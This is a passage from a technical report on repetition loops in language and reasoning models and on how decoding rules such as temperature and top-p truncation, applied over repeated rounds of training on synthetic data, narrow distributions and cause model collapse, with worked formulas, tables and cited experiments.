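Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more closely on a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed the model 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens, repeating each sentence 100 times in a row. They then compared each token's probability in each repetition with its probability in the sentence's first occurrence. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone.

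A single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further repetitions, the average token probability and the share of tokens that were the model's top choice both rose until they levelled off. The probability rose faster and higher for ordinary sentences than for random ones. Greedy decoding writes sentences that are probable to begin with, and these are the most likely to start a loop.

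The decoding rule strongly affects how often a model repeats a sentence. Suppose that at each position in a ten-token sentence, the model assigns probability 0.6 to the token that continues the repetition and 0.4 to a single alternative. Pure sampling repeats the whole sentence with probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The chance rises to 2.5% at T = 0.5 and 29% at T = 0.2, and greedy decoding repeats the sentence every time. Each repetition then raises the probability of repeating each token. If that probability reaches 0.99, even pure sampling will repeat the sentence about nine times out of ten.

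Other studies have found the same effect. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that it weakens for longer word sequences but remains strong under greedy decoding, and that random sampling reduces it considerably. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that ten repetitions markedly raised a sentence's probability in language models of every size tested, and that one shared token is enough to start the effect.

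### Repetition in the training text

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences were consecutive repeats, so the models cannot simply have copied their loops from that text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) argues that models learn to repeat from ordinary repetition, such as a name that recurs throughout an article.

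They scored each text by the share of its word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. They sorted the texts in five datasets by this score, divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive greedy output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. In a full run on Wikipedia, 47% of the word pairs in the output were repeats, compared with 3.6% in human text.

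Texts that differ in repetition also differ in subject and style, so this correlation could have other causes. In a more convincing second experiment, Li and colleagues hid 60% of the repeated sequences during training from the model's attention, the mechanism through which earlier words influence a prediction. The share of repeated pairs in the output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with a fall to 38% when they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

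The treatment also made the model worse at predicting held-out text, raising perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. Repetition evidently helps a model predict human text, and Li and colleagues traced the benefit to words tied to a text's theme. When they hid the earlier occurrences of such words, the model gave the later ones clearly lower probability, whereas the probability of repeated grammatical phrases hardly changed. The ability to predict that a surname from the first paragraph will return in the third therefore seems closely related to the tendency to loop.

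*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) had blamed the training objective instead. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving each correct next token a high probability, based on the human text so far. It puts little weight on which token ranks first, which is all that greedy decoding uses, and it never tests the model on text the model has written. Li and colleagues reply that methods built on this diagnosis work because they discourage learning from repeated words. They tested one such method, which cut repeated pairs from 47% to 12% by penalising all earlier words. Penalising only the repeated words, a fifth of the total, gave 18%. But penalising a random fifth still gave 23%, so most of the improvement did not depend on targeting repeated words. The data and the objective probably both contribute to repetition.

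Larger models loop less, up to a point. Li and colleagues found that repetition in the OPT family dropped sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and slowly after that. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer data can also help. The share of repeated pairs for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 48% to 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition. Fine-tuning instead on an instruction dataset made from Wikipedia text raised the share to 54%.

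### Loops in reasoning models

By the early 2020s, loops looked like a problem that bigger models and better data would solve. Loops returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. It sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty.

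They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The test has to be this strict because a looser one also counts harmless repetition. With 10 tokens and 10 appearances, the share of looping responses from the model QwQ-32B would have been 49% instead of 4%, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

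All nine models looped at low temperature, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Four of them were open models, three from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text written by its larger reasoning model R1. Training a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher" is called distillation, and it is one of the main uses of synthetic data. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Another student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%.

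A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as often as the teacher under the same decoding rule. From the gap between the two, Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the hardest third and 13% on the easiest.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models and settings on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. Among the distilled Qwen models, looping did fall with size, from 62% of tasks at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. But a later distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped on only 15%, and three sizes of Qwen3 all looped on 27% to 31%. How a model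 was trained seems to matter at least as much as its size.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which learning errors can cause loops. In the first, the step that makes progress is hard to learn, and an easy alternative leads back to where the model already was.

Suppose a teacher solves five equally common types of problem. At a certain point it writes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates the problem with probability 0.3. The correct step differs for each type, and the student cannot tell the types apart, so it has to use a single distribution for all five. Let q_0 be the probability it gives to restating and q_1 to q_5 the probabilities it gives to the five steps. Training maximises the average log-probability of the teacher's choices. With n types and a probability p of restating, this is

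p log q_0 + ((1 − p) / n) · (log q_1 + … + log q_n)

The maximum is where the student's probabilities match the overall frequencies in the data, which is Proposition 3.1 of the paper:

q_0 = p, and q_i = (1 − p) / n for each of the n steps

In the example, restating keeps its 0.30, but the 0.70 splits into five shares of 0.14. The student now ranks restating first, although the teacher preferred to make progress every time. After restating the problem, the student is back at the same point and faces the same choice. Lowering the temperature then has opposite effects on the two models:

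| Chance of restating | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 30% | 30% |
| T = 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| T = 0.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Restating comes first whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. Three indistinguishable types are enough when p = 0.3, and ten are enough even if the teacher restates the problem only one time in ten.

Real students rarely confuse cases so completely, so Pipis and colleagues also trained a small network on an artificial task. A start node leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The training examples are walks that move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Such networks have difficulty learning which path to take at the junction. With greedy decoding, the trained network mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases,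 compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the network learned which one to take, and the loops disappeared.

A real model shows signs of the same thing. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on one AIME problem, repeating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues took the text up to the start of the loop and sampled 50 continuations from OpenThinker3-1.5B and 50 from its teacher, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, which they used as a judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and only one of the student's.

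### Errors that come back

Loops can also appear when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the walk follows one of the five paths at random and, if the path was wrong, returns to the start and repeats the process. A perfectly trained network would give each path a probability of 0.2. The actual network was slightly off, giving some paths perhaps 0.25 and others 0.15.

Such small errors would do little harm if they changed from one visit to the next, because greedy decoding would then try different paths. But the network ranked the same option first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The second-ranked option also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never takes it, so the errors persist without the self-reinforcement described above. With greedy decoding, the network took its most-used path about 12 times per attempt on average and found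 the goal in only 44% of cases, compared with about 99% when it sampled at a temperature above zero.

The two versions of the task explain why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Raising it makes the network try other options, but leaves the learned probabilities as they were. Where the errors were small, this was enough, and at T = 1 the student's walks were as long as the teacher's, at about 30 steps. Where the right step was hard to learn, the student needed 67 steps on average in a variant with some exploration, while a perfect learner needed 25. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Pipis and colleagues retrained the networks after a reader found a programming error.)

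### What each remedy changes

Repetition penalties change token scores during decoding without changing the model. *CTRL* (2019), which introduced a model of the same name, divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a constant θ, and found that a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance with greedy decoding. At θ = 1.2, a logit of 6 becomes 5, which makes the token 2.7 times less likely relative to an unused one. A logit of 12 becomes 10, which makes it 7.4 times less likely. The penalty therefore depends on the absolute size of the logits, although only their differences affect the original probabilities. Applied as written, the formula also makes repeated tokens with negative logits more likely, since −6 becomes −5.

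This penalty is the same whether a token has appeared once or a hundred times, so a loop that keeps gaining probability can outgrow it. A frequency penalty addresses this by subtracting a fixed amount from a token's logit for every earlier use, but in a long text it penalizes common words most. At 0.3 per use, a word that has appeared 50 times loses 15 from its logit and becomes about three million times less likely. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) shows QwQ-32B breaking down under this setting. The model repeated one token until the penalty ruled it out, then began repeating another. The repetition penalty did better in the paper's tests, but at low temperatures it still left loops in up to about 4% of responses.

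Ginart and colleagues propose a more selective penalty based on file compression, which saves space by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies. The penalty covers the last 512 tokens and grows with the length of the sequence that a token would repeat, so reusing a single common word adds only a small penalty. This method removed practically all loops from the output of two reasoning models, even with greedy decoding, and left their accuracy unchanged.

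These penalties also move the text away from the model's own distribution, because they discourage even the words and phrases that ought to recur. This matters for synthetic data, and a repetition penalty changed the outcome of one recursive experiment described later.

Unlikelihood training changes the model itself. Welleck and colleagues add a term to the training loss that punishes a high probability for unwanted tokens:

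loss = −log p(x) − α · Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

Here x is the correct next token, c runs over the unwanted tokens, and α sets the weight of the new term. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3α to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only about 0.1α. In the basic version, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already appeared, except the correct one. In a second version, the model writes continuations with greedy decoding and is penalized for the sequences it repeats. This addresses the criticism that ordinary training never tests a model on its own text.

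They tested unlikelihood training on a model trained on Wikipedia, where 44% of the four-word sequences in greedy output were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The basic version reduced repeats to 28%, and both versions together reduced them to 6%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. But when Xu and colleagues repeated their test on models trained with unlikelihood, the probability of a sentence still rose each time it occurred.

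Their own method, DITTO, targets the feedback directly by training the model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times, teaching it to halve each token's probability with every repetition. After this training, probabilities fell as a sentence recurred, and held-out perplexity improved slightly. But 22% of the four-word sequences in greedy output were still repeats, because the method only targets whole sentences.

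Changing the decoding rule did more than any of this retraining. When Xu and colleagues switched the original model from greedy decoding to top-p at 0.9, repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 1.4%, close to the human figure of 1.1%. Randomness breaks most loops before they build up, but it does not remove the tendency to loop. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models still fell into loops of digits at a temperature of 1.

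### Loops in stored text

Looping responses make up a larger share of a dataset's tokens than of its documents, because they usually run on to the length limit. Suppose that 4% of responses loop for 30,000 tokens and the rest average 10,000. The looping responses then make up 11% of all tokens, and ordinary training gives every token equal weight.

A much smaller share can change a model. In the version of the path-finding task with a hard choice at the junction, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only looped. This had no noticeable effect at the beginning of a walk. But once the trained network had begun to loop, its probability of continuing to loop rose towards 1, whereas without those examples the probability stayed roughly constant. If language models behave the same way, a few loops in the training data would make the next model's loops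 harder to leave, without making it start looping much more often.

Exact loops are easy to find and delete, for example with the 30-token test, but deleting them removes more responses to hard problems than to easy ones, because hard problems cause more loops. At the rates for OpenThinker3-1.5B, filtering 100 greedy responses to hard problems and 100 to easy ones would leave 49 and 87, so the share of hard problems would drop from 50% to 36%. A filter for exact repetition also misses text that repeats the same ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models often do this for a while before they begin to repeat themselves word for word.

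Removing the repetition restores only some of the vocabulary that greedy decoding leaves out. In Welleck and colleagues' experiments, the human continuations contained 19,800 different words and the greedy ones 10,800. After both kinds of unlikelihood training, the greedy continuations repeated little but still contained only 15,400 different words.

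## How the cut passes into the next model, in theory

Ordinary training passes on to the next model whatever changes a decoding rule made to the text. Simple mathematical models show how the harm depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, the amount of data and the number of rounds of training.

### Training copies the decoded frequencies

Under the usual training objective, maximum likelihood, the best-fitting model matches the frequencies in its training text, as in the bridge example. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* derives this for a softmax model that treats every context separately. As the dataset grows, these frequencies approach the teacher's probabilities after its decoding settings are applied. A student trained on enough ferry sentences written at T = 0.7 will therefore give "fog" a probability of 0.646, compared with the teacher's 0.50. Sampling this student at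 T = 1 is equivalent to sampling the teacher at T = 0.7. If the student is also sampled at T = 0.7, the result matches the teacher at T = 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7).

How much held-out perplexity rises depends heavily on the sampling rule. If human text follows the original six probabilities, a perfect model has a perplexity of 4.15 at this position, and a student trained on cooled text has 4.39. A student trained on top-p text with p = 0.85 gives "strike" and "whale" zero probability, which makes its perplexity infinite. Real networks never output an exact zero, but if the student gives each of the two words a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is still about 11.

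### One round with a Zipf tail

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how a cut changes the value of extra data. They used a very simple learner that Marcus Hutter had proposed. Its world consists of items numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which could stand for facts or skills. Item i appears with probability p_i proportional to i^(−β), where β > 1, and has one correct answer. The learner memorises every item in its training data and fails on all the others, so its test error is the total probability of the items it has never seen.

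In N samples of uncut data, item i appears N·p_i times on average. The learner has probably seen an item if this number is at least about 1, which holds up to about rank N^(1/β). The total probability of items beyond rank m is roughly m^(−(β−1)), because the sum of i^(−β) from m onwards behaves like the integral of x^(−β). Substituting m = N^(1/β) gives an error of about N^(−(β−1)/β).

Now let the decoding rule remove every item past rank k. No amount of data will show these items to the learner, so their probability stays in the error for good:

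error ≈ N^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The two terms are equal at N = k^β, and beyond that point more data hardly helps. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the error is about N^(−1/3) + 0.01, and that point comes at about a million samples. This cut is mild, since the missing items have a combined probability of only 0.77% once the constants are included.

A generator trained on limited data makes a similar cut, whatever the decoding rule. If it trained on N_0 samples, it can produce only the items up to about rank N_0^(1/β). A generator trained on a million samples stops near rank 10,000, so a deliberate cut at rank 50,000 would make little further difference.

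Low temperature works differently. Cooling turns probabilities proportional to i^(−β) into ones proportional to i^(−β/T). The new exponent, β' = β/T, is larger than β when T is below 1, so the tail falls away faster. The learner now sees items only up to about rank N^(1/β'). The test still uses the original distribution, in which the probability beyond rank m is m^(−(β−1)), so

error ≈ N^(−(β−1)/β')

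At T = 0.7, an exponent of β = 1.5 becomes 2.14, and the error falls as N^(−0.23) instead of N^(−0.33). The error keeps falling as data is added, but halving it takes about 20 times as much data instead of 8.

In the conference version of *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues state this result backwards. They say that temperatures above 1 cause narrowing, which they describe as a shift to a smaller exponent. But a smaller exponent means a heavier tail, and by their own formula the error would then fall faster. Their expression for a tempered tail gives a larger exponent at temperatures below 1, and their proof of the error rate works for that case too.

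The table compares the three kinds of data for β = 1.5, with the constant factors included.

| Samples | Error on uncut data | Error with only the top 10,000 items | Error on data cooled to T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 9.4% | 9.4% | 15% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.77% | 0.61% |

Low-temperature sampling does more harm than truncation until the dataset reaches roughly 400 million samples. Above that size, truncation does more harm, because the low-temperature data still contains every item.

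Raising the sampling temperature slightly would make this learner improve faster, since rare items would come up more often and their answers would still be right. This is a good reason not to use the theoretical model to choose a temperature, because its tail contains no errors, and errors are the main reason people cut the tail of a real language model.

### The early experiments

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to compute the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. The models that generated the data had trained on 300 million correct examples. The base-10 generator could identify 13 of the GCDs up to 100, and for the rest it usually answered with the largest common divisor it had learned to identify. New models trained on a billion of its answers also identified only 13, while models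 trained on a billion correct answers identified 31. In base 1000, the figures were 22 and 33.

The generated answers helped at first. After 60 million examples in base 1000, models trained on them had learned 22 GCDs, compared with 13 for models trained on correct answers. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the generator had removed the hard cases, which made the early training signal cleaner. The cut in this experiment came from what the generator had failed to learn, so the experiment supports the idea of a plateau but provides little evidence about decoding.

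Their experiment with Llama 2 did use a narrow decoding rule. They divided Wikipedia text into about 2.2 million pieces of 128 tokens, gave the 7-billion-parameter model the first 96 tokens of each, and had it write the last 32 at T = 0.9 and top-p = 0.9. They then fine-tuned the original model on the new endings and repeated the process. The first generated dataset was less useful for training than human text, but still useful, and the second was much less useful. Every round used the same decoding settings, so these runs can't separate the effect of decoding from the effects of finite data and imperfect fitting.

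In a simulation with sequences of numbers, each model learned which number tends to follow which, and later models trained on the output of earlier ones. The decline over the rounds was mild with pure sampling, but top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9 each made it significantly worse.

### Repeating the same rule

Suppose that every model fits its data perfectly, that the data are unlimited, and that each round replaces all the old text. Tempering then compounds. Each round raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, so after n rounds they are proportional to

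p_i^(1/T^n)

In theory, n rounds of sampling and training at temperature T have the same effect as a single round at temperature T^n. Nine rounds at 0.9 are equivalent to one at 0.39, and nine at 0.7 to one at 0.04. If a model starts with a 60/40 choice between two words, nine rounds at 0.9 shift it to about 74/26, while nine at 0.7 raise the likelier word's probability above 99.99%. Srivastava points out that no token ever disappears completely.

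Truncation, by contrast, can reach a point where repeating it changes nothing. Top-k gets there in one round, since the k tokens it keeps are also the k most likely tokens in the next round. Top-p usually takes longer. Applied to the ferry distribution with p = 0.85, it first keeps four tokens, and rescaling raises their probabilities to 0.556, 0.222, 0.133 and 0.089. The top three now reach 0.85, so the next round drops "ice". Rescaling gives 0.610, 0.244 and 0.146, and the top two are now enough, so the following round drops the third token. "Fog" and "wind" then have probabilities of 0.714 and 0.286, and both stay because neither reaches 0.85 alone.

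| Probability of "fog" | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 9 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.628 | 0.882 | 1 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.646 | 0.916 | over 0.9999 | 1 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 0.556 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

Repeated top-p sampling stops removing tokens only when the least likely remaining token has a probability above 1 − p. Fewer than 1/(1 − p) tokens can each have a probability that high, so repeated top-p at 0.95 leaves at most 19 tokens in any context, however many there were at the start. If 400 tokens start out equally likely, 254 remain after nine rounds, and it takes 70 rounds to reach 19.

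Repeated narrowing can also lead to the loops described in the previous section. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) applies repeated tempering to a table in which each row lists the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state. Each row gradually concentrates on its largest entry, until every state has only one successor. Because the number of states is finite, the process must eventually revisit one, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. If "rain" is most often followed by "and", and "and" by "rain", the final model writes "rain and rain and rain" without end, even at T = 1. A language model that reads thousands of earlier tokens has vastly more states, so its cycles could be very long.

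### Keeping the old data in the pool

Replacing all the data in every round is an extreme case. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied a loop that keeps all earlier data. A model starts with a fixed set of outside data, samples an output, adds it to the training data and retrains on all of it. The outputs come from a finite list and could be tokens, sentences or broader categories.

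Their theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that the function that changes the model's probabilities before sampling is continuous and preserves the ranking of the outputs. Unless it leaves the probabilities unchanged, the function must also either always widen or always narrow the gap between the most and least likely members of any group of outputs, measured by their shares within the group. Softmax temperature meets these conditions, with T below 1 widening the gap and T above 1 narrowing it. Top-k and top-p are not continuous, because a tiny change in probability can remove a token. The second assumption is that each trained model stays within a small distance δ of the frequencies in the pool.

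With T below 1, the model eventually gives nearly all the probability to a few outputs, and in the limit of a perfect fit, a single output gets all of it from almost every starting point. With T above 1, the outputs become equally likely, except for any whose probability stays near zero. In both cases the pool eventually retains nothing of the original distribution. Adding a small amount of outside data in each round doesn't change this, since Marchi and colleagues can treat its effect as part of the error they already allow for.

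The theorem gives the loop's end point but not its speed, and keeping the old data makes the loop much slower. In the 60/40 example, each round could add a synthetic dataset as large as the original one. After nine such rounds at T = 0.9, a perfectly fitted model has moved only to about 62/38, compared with 74/26 when each round replaces the data. At T = 0.7 it reaches 70/30, whereas replacing the data gives the likelier word more than 99.99%. The original text still makes up a tenth of the pool after nine rounds, so the less likely word cannot have fallen below 4%.

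At T = 1, the pool drifts without a preferred direction. If the fitting errors also average to zero, the total drift stays limited however long the loop runs, and a larger starting pool makes the drift smaller. With a perfect fit, this is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with 1,000 balls, 600 of them red, the final share of red typically lies within two percentage points of 60%.

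Sampling at a temperature other than 1 adds a small bias in the same direction every time, and accumulating data can only delay its effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites earlier proofs that accumulating data prevents collapse, but those proofs concern models that sample from their own distribution without a bias.

### Pure sampling with limited data

If each round does replace the data, finite samples narrow the distribution even under pure sampling. A short argument gives the rate. Suppose the data contain N examples of one context, and draw two tokens from a model that fits them perfectly. With probability 1/N, both draws copy the same example and must match. Otherwise they copy two different examples, which match with the old collision probability C. The new collision probability is therefore 1/N + (1 − 1/N)·C on average, and after n rounds

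1 − C_n = (1 − 1/N)^n · (1 − C_0)

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* proves this formula as part of its main theorem. For the ferry context, where C starts at 0.316, nine rounds with 1,000 examples each raise it only to 0.322. With ten examples per round, it would reach 0.735. A single round at T = 0.7 raises it to 0.458 even with unlimited data. So decoding should narrow the text more than finite sampling does in common contexts, but finite sampling can narrow it as much in rare ones. Most contexts in real text are rare, although a network can also learn about them from similar contexts.

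The loop ends when a single token has all the probability. The expected number of rounds lies between roughly N and N², and simulations in the same paper suggest it is closer to N. For the ferry context with 1,000 examples, the lower bound is about 820 rounds.

Pure sampling and cooling also differ in which token is left at the end. Under pure sampling, the probability that token i is the last one left equals its original probability p_i, so "whale" would be the last token in 4% of such loops. If a thousand separate loops ran to the end, their final tokens together would roughly reproduce the original distribution, although each loop would have lost all its variety. With cooling and plenty of data, "fog" is the last token in practically all of them. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that pure sampling ends in one outcome for a much wider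 class of outputs, including continuous quantities and whole curves.

### What fresh data changes

Including human text in every round limits how much probability a token can lose. If a share λ of each dataset comes from the original distribution, a model that fits the data perfectly gives every token at least λ times its original probability p_i, regardless of the decoding rule used to generate the rest. With 10% human text and 90% top-p text, "whale" keeps a probability of at least 0.004, a tenth of its original value.

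However, a floor does not remove the bias. The table shows the split at which the 60/40 choice settles when each round combines new synthetic text with a fixed share of fresh human text, assuming each model fits its training data perfectly.

| Share of human text | T = 0.9 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| 10% | 81/19 | 94/6 |
| 50% | 61/39 | 66/34 |

When a choice is near 50/50, tempering multiplies any small imbalance by about 1/T, and mixing in a share λ of human text multiplies it by 1 − λ. The imbalance dies out only if 1 − λ is less than T. At T = 0.7, keeping the choice even takes more than 30% human text. With 10%, a chance imbalance grows until the split is about 93/7. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports more generally that mixed loops stay safe only while the synthetic share is below a bound that depends on the task. In this example,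 the bound also depends on the temperature.

With pure sampling, fresh data works much better. Borkar proved that any constant share of it, however small, keeps the long-run average of the distribution equal to the original, though the distribution still fluctuates randomly around that average. With ten examples per round and 10% fresh data, the ferry context would settle at an average collision probability of 0.57, instead of reaching 1 as it would without fresh data. With 1,000 examples per round, it would stay at 0.32.

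Reusing the same human examples in each round also helps. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* gives a sufficient condition for staying close to the first model, which requires exponentially fewer synthetic examples than real ones. This condition provides a worst-case guarantee and does not mark the point where collapse begins. In the paper's formula, the collision probability stays near its starting value even when synthetic examples far outnumber real ones, provided there are enough real ones. In one of the paper's simulations, each round drew ten examples at random from the real data and the output of all earlier models, and only one of 100 runs had collapsed to a single token after 500 rounds.

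For the memorising learner, a small share of uncut data eventually undoes the damage from the cut. If a share π of the samples is uncut, the error stays on its plateau until N reaches about k^β/π, then falls again at the rate that the uncut samples alone would give. With k = 10,000, β = 1.5 and 2% uncut data, the plateau lasts from one million to about 50 million samples. The GCD models showed a similar delay. In base 1000, eight of ten runs with 9% generated data eventually learned a GCD that the generator had not learned. Two of ten did so with 50% generated data, and none did with 73% before the experiment ended at around three billion examples.

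One could also add only the missing part of the tail, but where the addition starts matters. If the cut is at rank 10,000 and someone adds real data from rank 20,000 onwards, the items in between are still missing. Dohmatob and colleagues call such an addition worthless because the error still levels off. That seems too harsh, since in this example the error would level off at 0.22% instead of 0.77%.

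The full repair depends on each item having one correct answer, so that a single real example is enough to learn it. For most next-word choices, the model instead has to learn how often each word occurs. Enlarging the dataset without changing its mixture then only helps the model learn that mixture more precisely. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their simulations with several possible answers, the sharp recovery becomes a gentle S-shaped curve.

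### Where real training departs from the theory

The calculations above treat each context separately and assume that the model reproduces the frequencies in its data. But a neural network shares its parameters across all contexts, and its errors can add variety as well as remove it. If each round of fitting spread 2% of the probability evenly across the vocabulary, nine rounds would redistribute 17% of it, which could easily outweigh the slow narrowing from pure sampling. Something like this may happen in practice, as when Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output at T = 1 and the collision probability of its text fell, although the formula for pure sampling predicts a rise. Srivastava places this result outside the theory. It is discussed in detail with the experiments later in this report.

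The theory also treats the contexts as fixed, but in a real loop the model writes most of its own context. If a rule removes "strike", the next model also isn't trained on any text that would have followed the word. Openings from human text limit this effect because they keep supplying contexts that the model might not have produced.

The theory also assumes that each round makes new random draws. Liu and Han show that software can break this assumption by reusing the same random numbers in every round, which makes variety fall much faster than the theory predicts.

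Perhaps the biggest gap between theory and practice is that developers don't usually use synthetic data in a closed loop. Many datasets go through only one round, with human text as part of the input. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no sign of degradation after one round of large-scale training on rephrased text, but finds patterns typical of collapse with textbook-style synthetic text. A model that rephrases a human document can copy rare names and facts from it, whereas a model writing a textbook has to draw much more of its content from its own distribution. If that explains the difference, the theory fits textbook-style data better than rephrased text.

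## When training on truncated samples improves a model

For the memorising learner in the previous section, every item removed by truncation was a loss. But when a task needs only one good answer, a model may do better without the tail of unlikely outputs. The idea dates from work on machine translation in 2016. Its most striking success came in 2026, when models got better at programming by training on their own unchecked output.

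### Learning from a teacher's best guess

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted to make translation models smaller. They used an English–German teacher with 221 million parameters to translate every English sentence in the training set, running beam search with a width of five and keeping only the most probable translation the search found. They then trained a student with 84 million parameters on these translations instead of the human ones.

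The table compares this student with two others of the same size. One learned from human translations alone, and the other also learned to match the teacher's full next-word probabilities. Higher BLEU scores are better.

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity on human translations | Probability of the greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
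| Student, also teacher's probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, teacher's beam-search output | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

Training a student model on its teacher's beam-search output raised the student's BLEU score with greedy decoding by 4.2 points and nearly tripled its perplexity. Both changes occurred because the student concentrated its probability on fewer wordings. A single good translation is enough for a high BLEU score, but perplexity rises when the student assigns low probability to other acceptable wordings. Beam search also became largely unnecessary, since the student with greedy decoding ran ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search and scored only 0.6 points lower.

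Kim and Rush suggest that a small network wastes parameters modeling every possible translation. The problem is easiest to see in models that choose all the words of a translation at once. Suppose half the human translators render a German phrase as "thank you" and half as "many thanks". A model that picks each word independently will write "thank thanks" or "many you" half the time. It won't make these errors if it trains on the output of a teacher model that always writes "thank you". *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) describes the teacher's translations as less complex and more deterministic than human ones, and notes that training on them became standard for this kind of model. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) instead suggests that the teacher's output helps the way extra training examples do.

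Kim and Rush also improved the teacher with its own output, though they needed human translations to select it. For each sentence, they chose whichever of 35 beam-search candidates was closest to the human translation, then fine-tuned the teacher on those choices. This raised its score with greedy decoding from 17.7 to 19.6.

### Simple self-distillation

A team at Apple dispensed with both the larger teacher and the human answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, collected about 10,000 programming-contest problems and sampled one solution to each from the model they wanted to improve. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but did not check whether any program worked. Then they fine-tuned the model on the solutions in the ordinary way. (Many other methods called self-distillation give the model extra information,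 such as feedback on a failed attempt. This one does not.)

For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.6, followed by top-k truncation at 20 and then top-p truncation at 0.8. The high temperature makes the token probabilities more even, and the two truncation steps remove the least likely tokens.

They tested the models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems from February to May 2025, with ten attempts at each. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all of a problem's tests. If c of n attempts are correct, the usual estimate is

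pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A problem with one correct attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@5 of 50%.

| Model | Settings for the training samples | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | T = 1.6, k = 20, p = 0.8 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
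| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | T = 1.6, k = 20, p = 0.8 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
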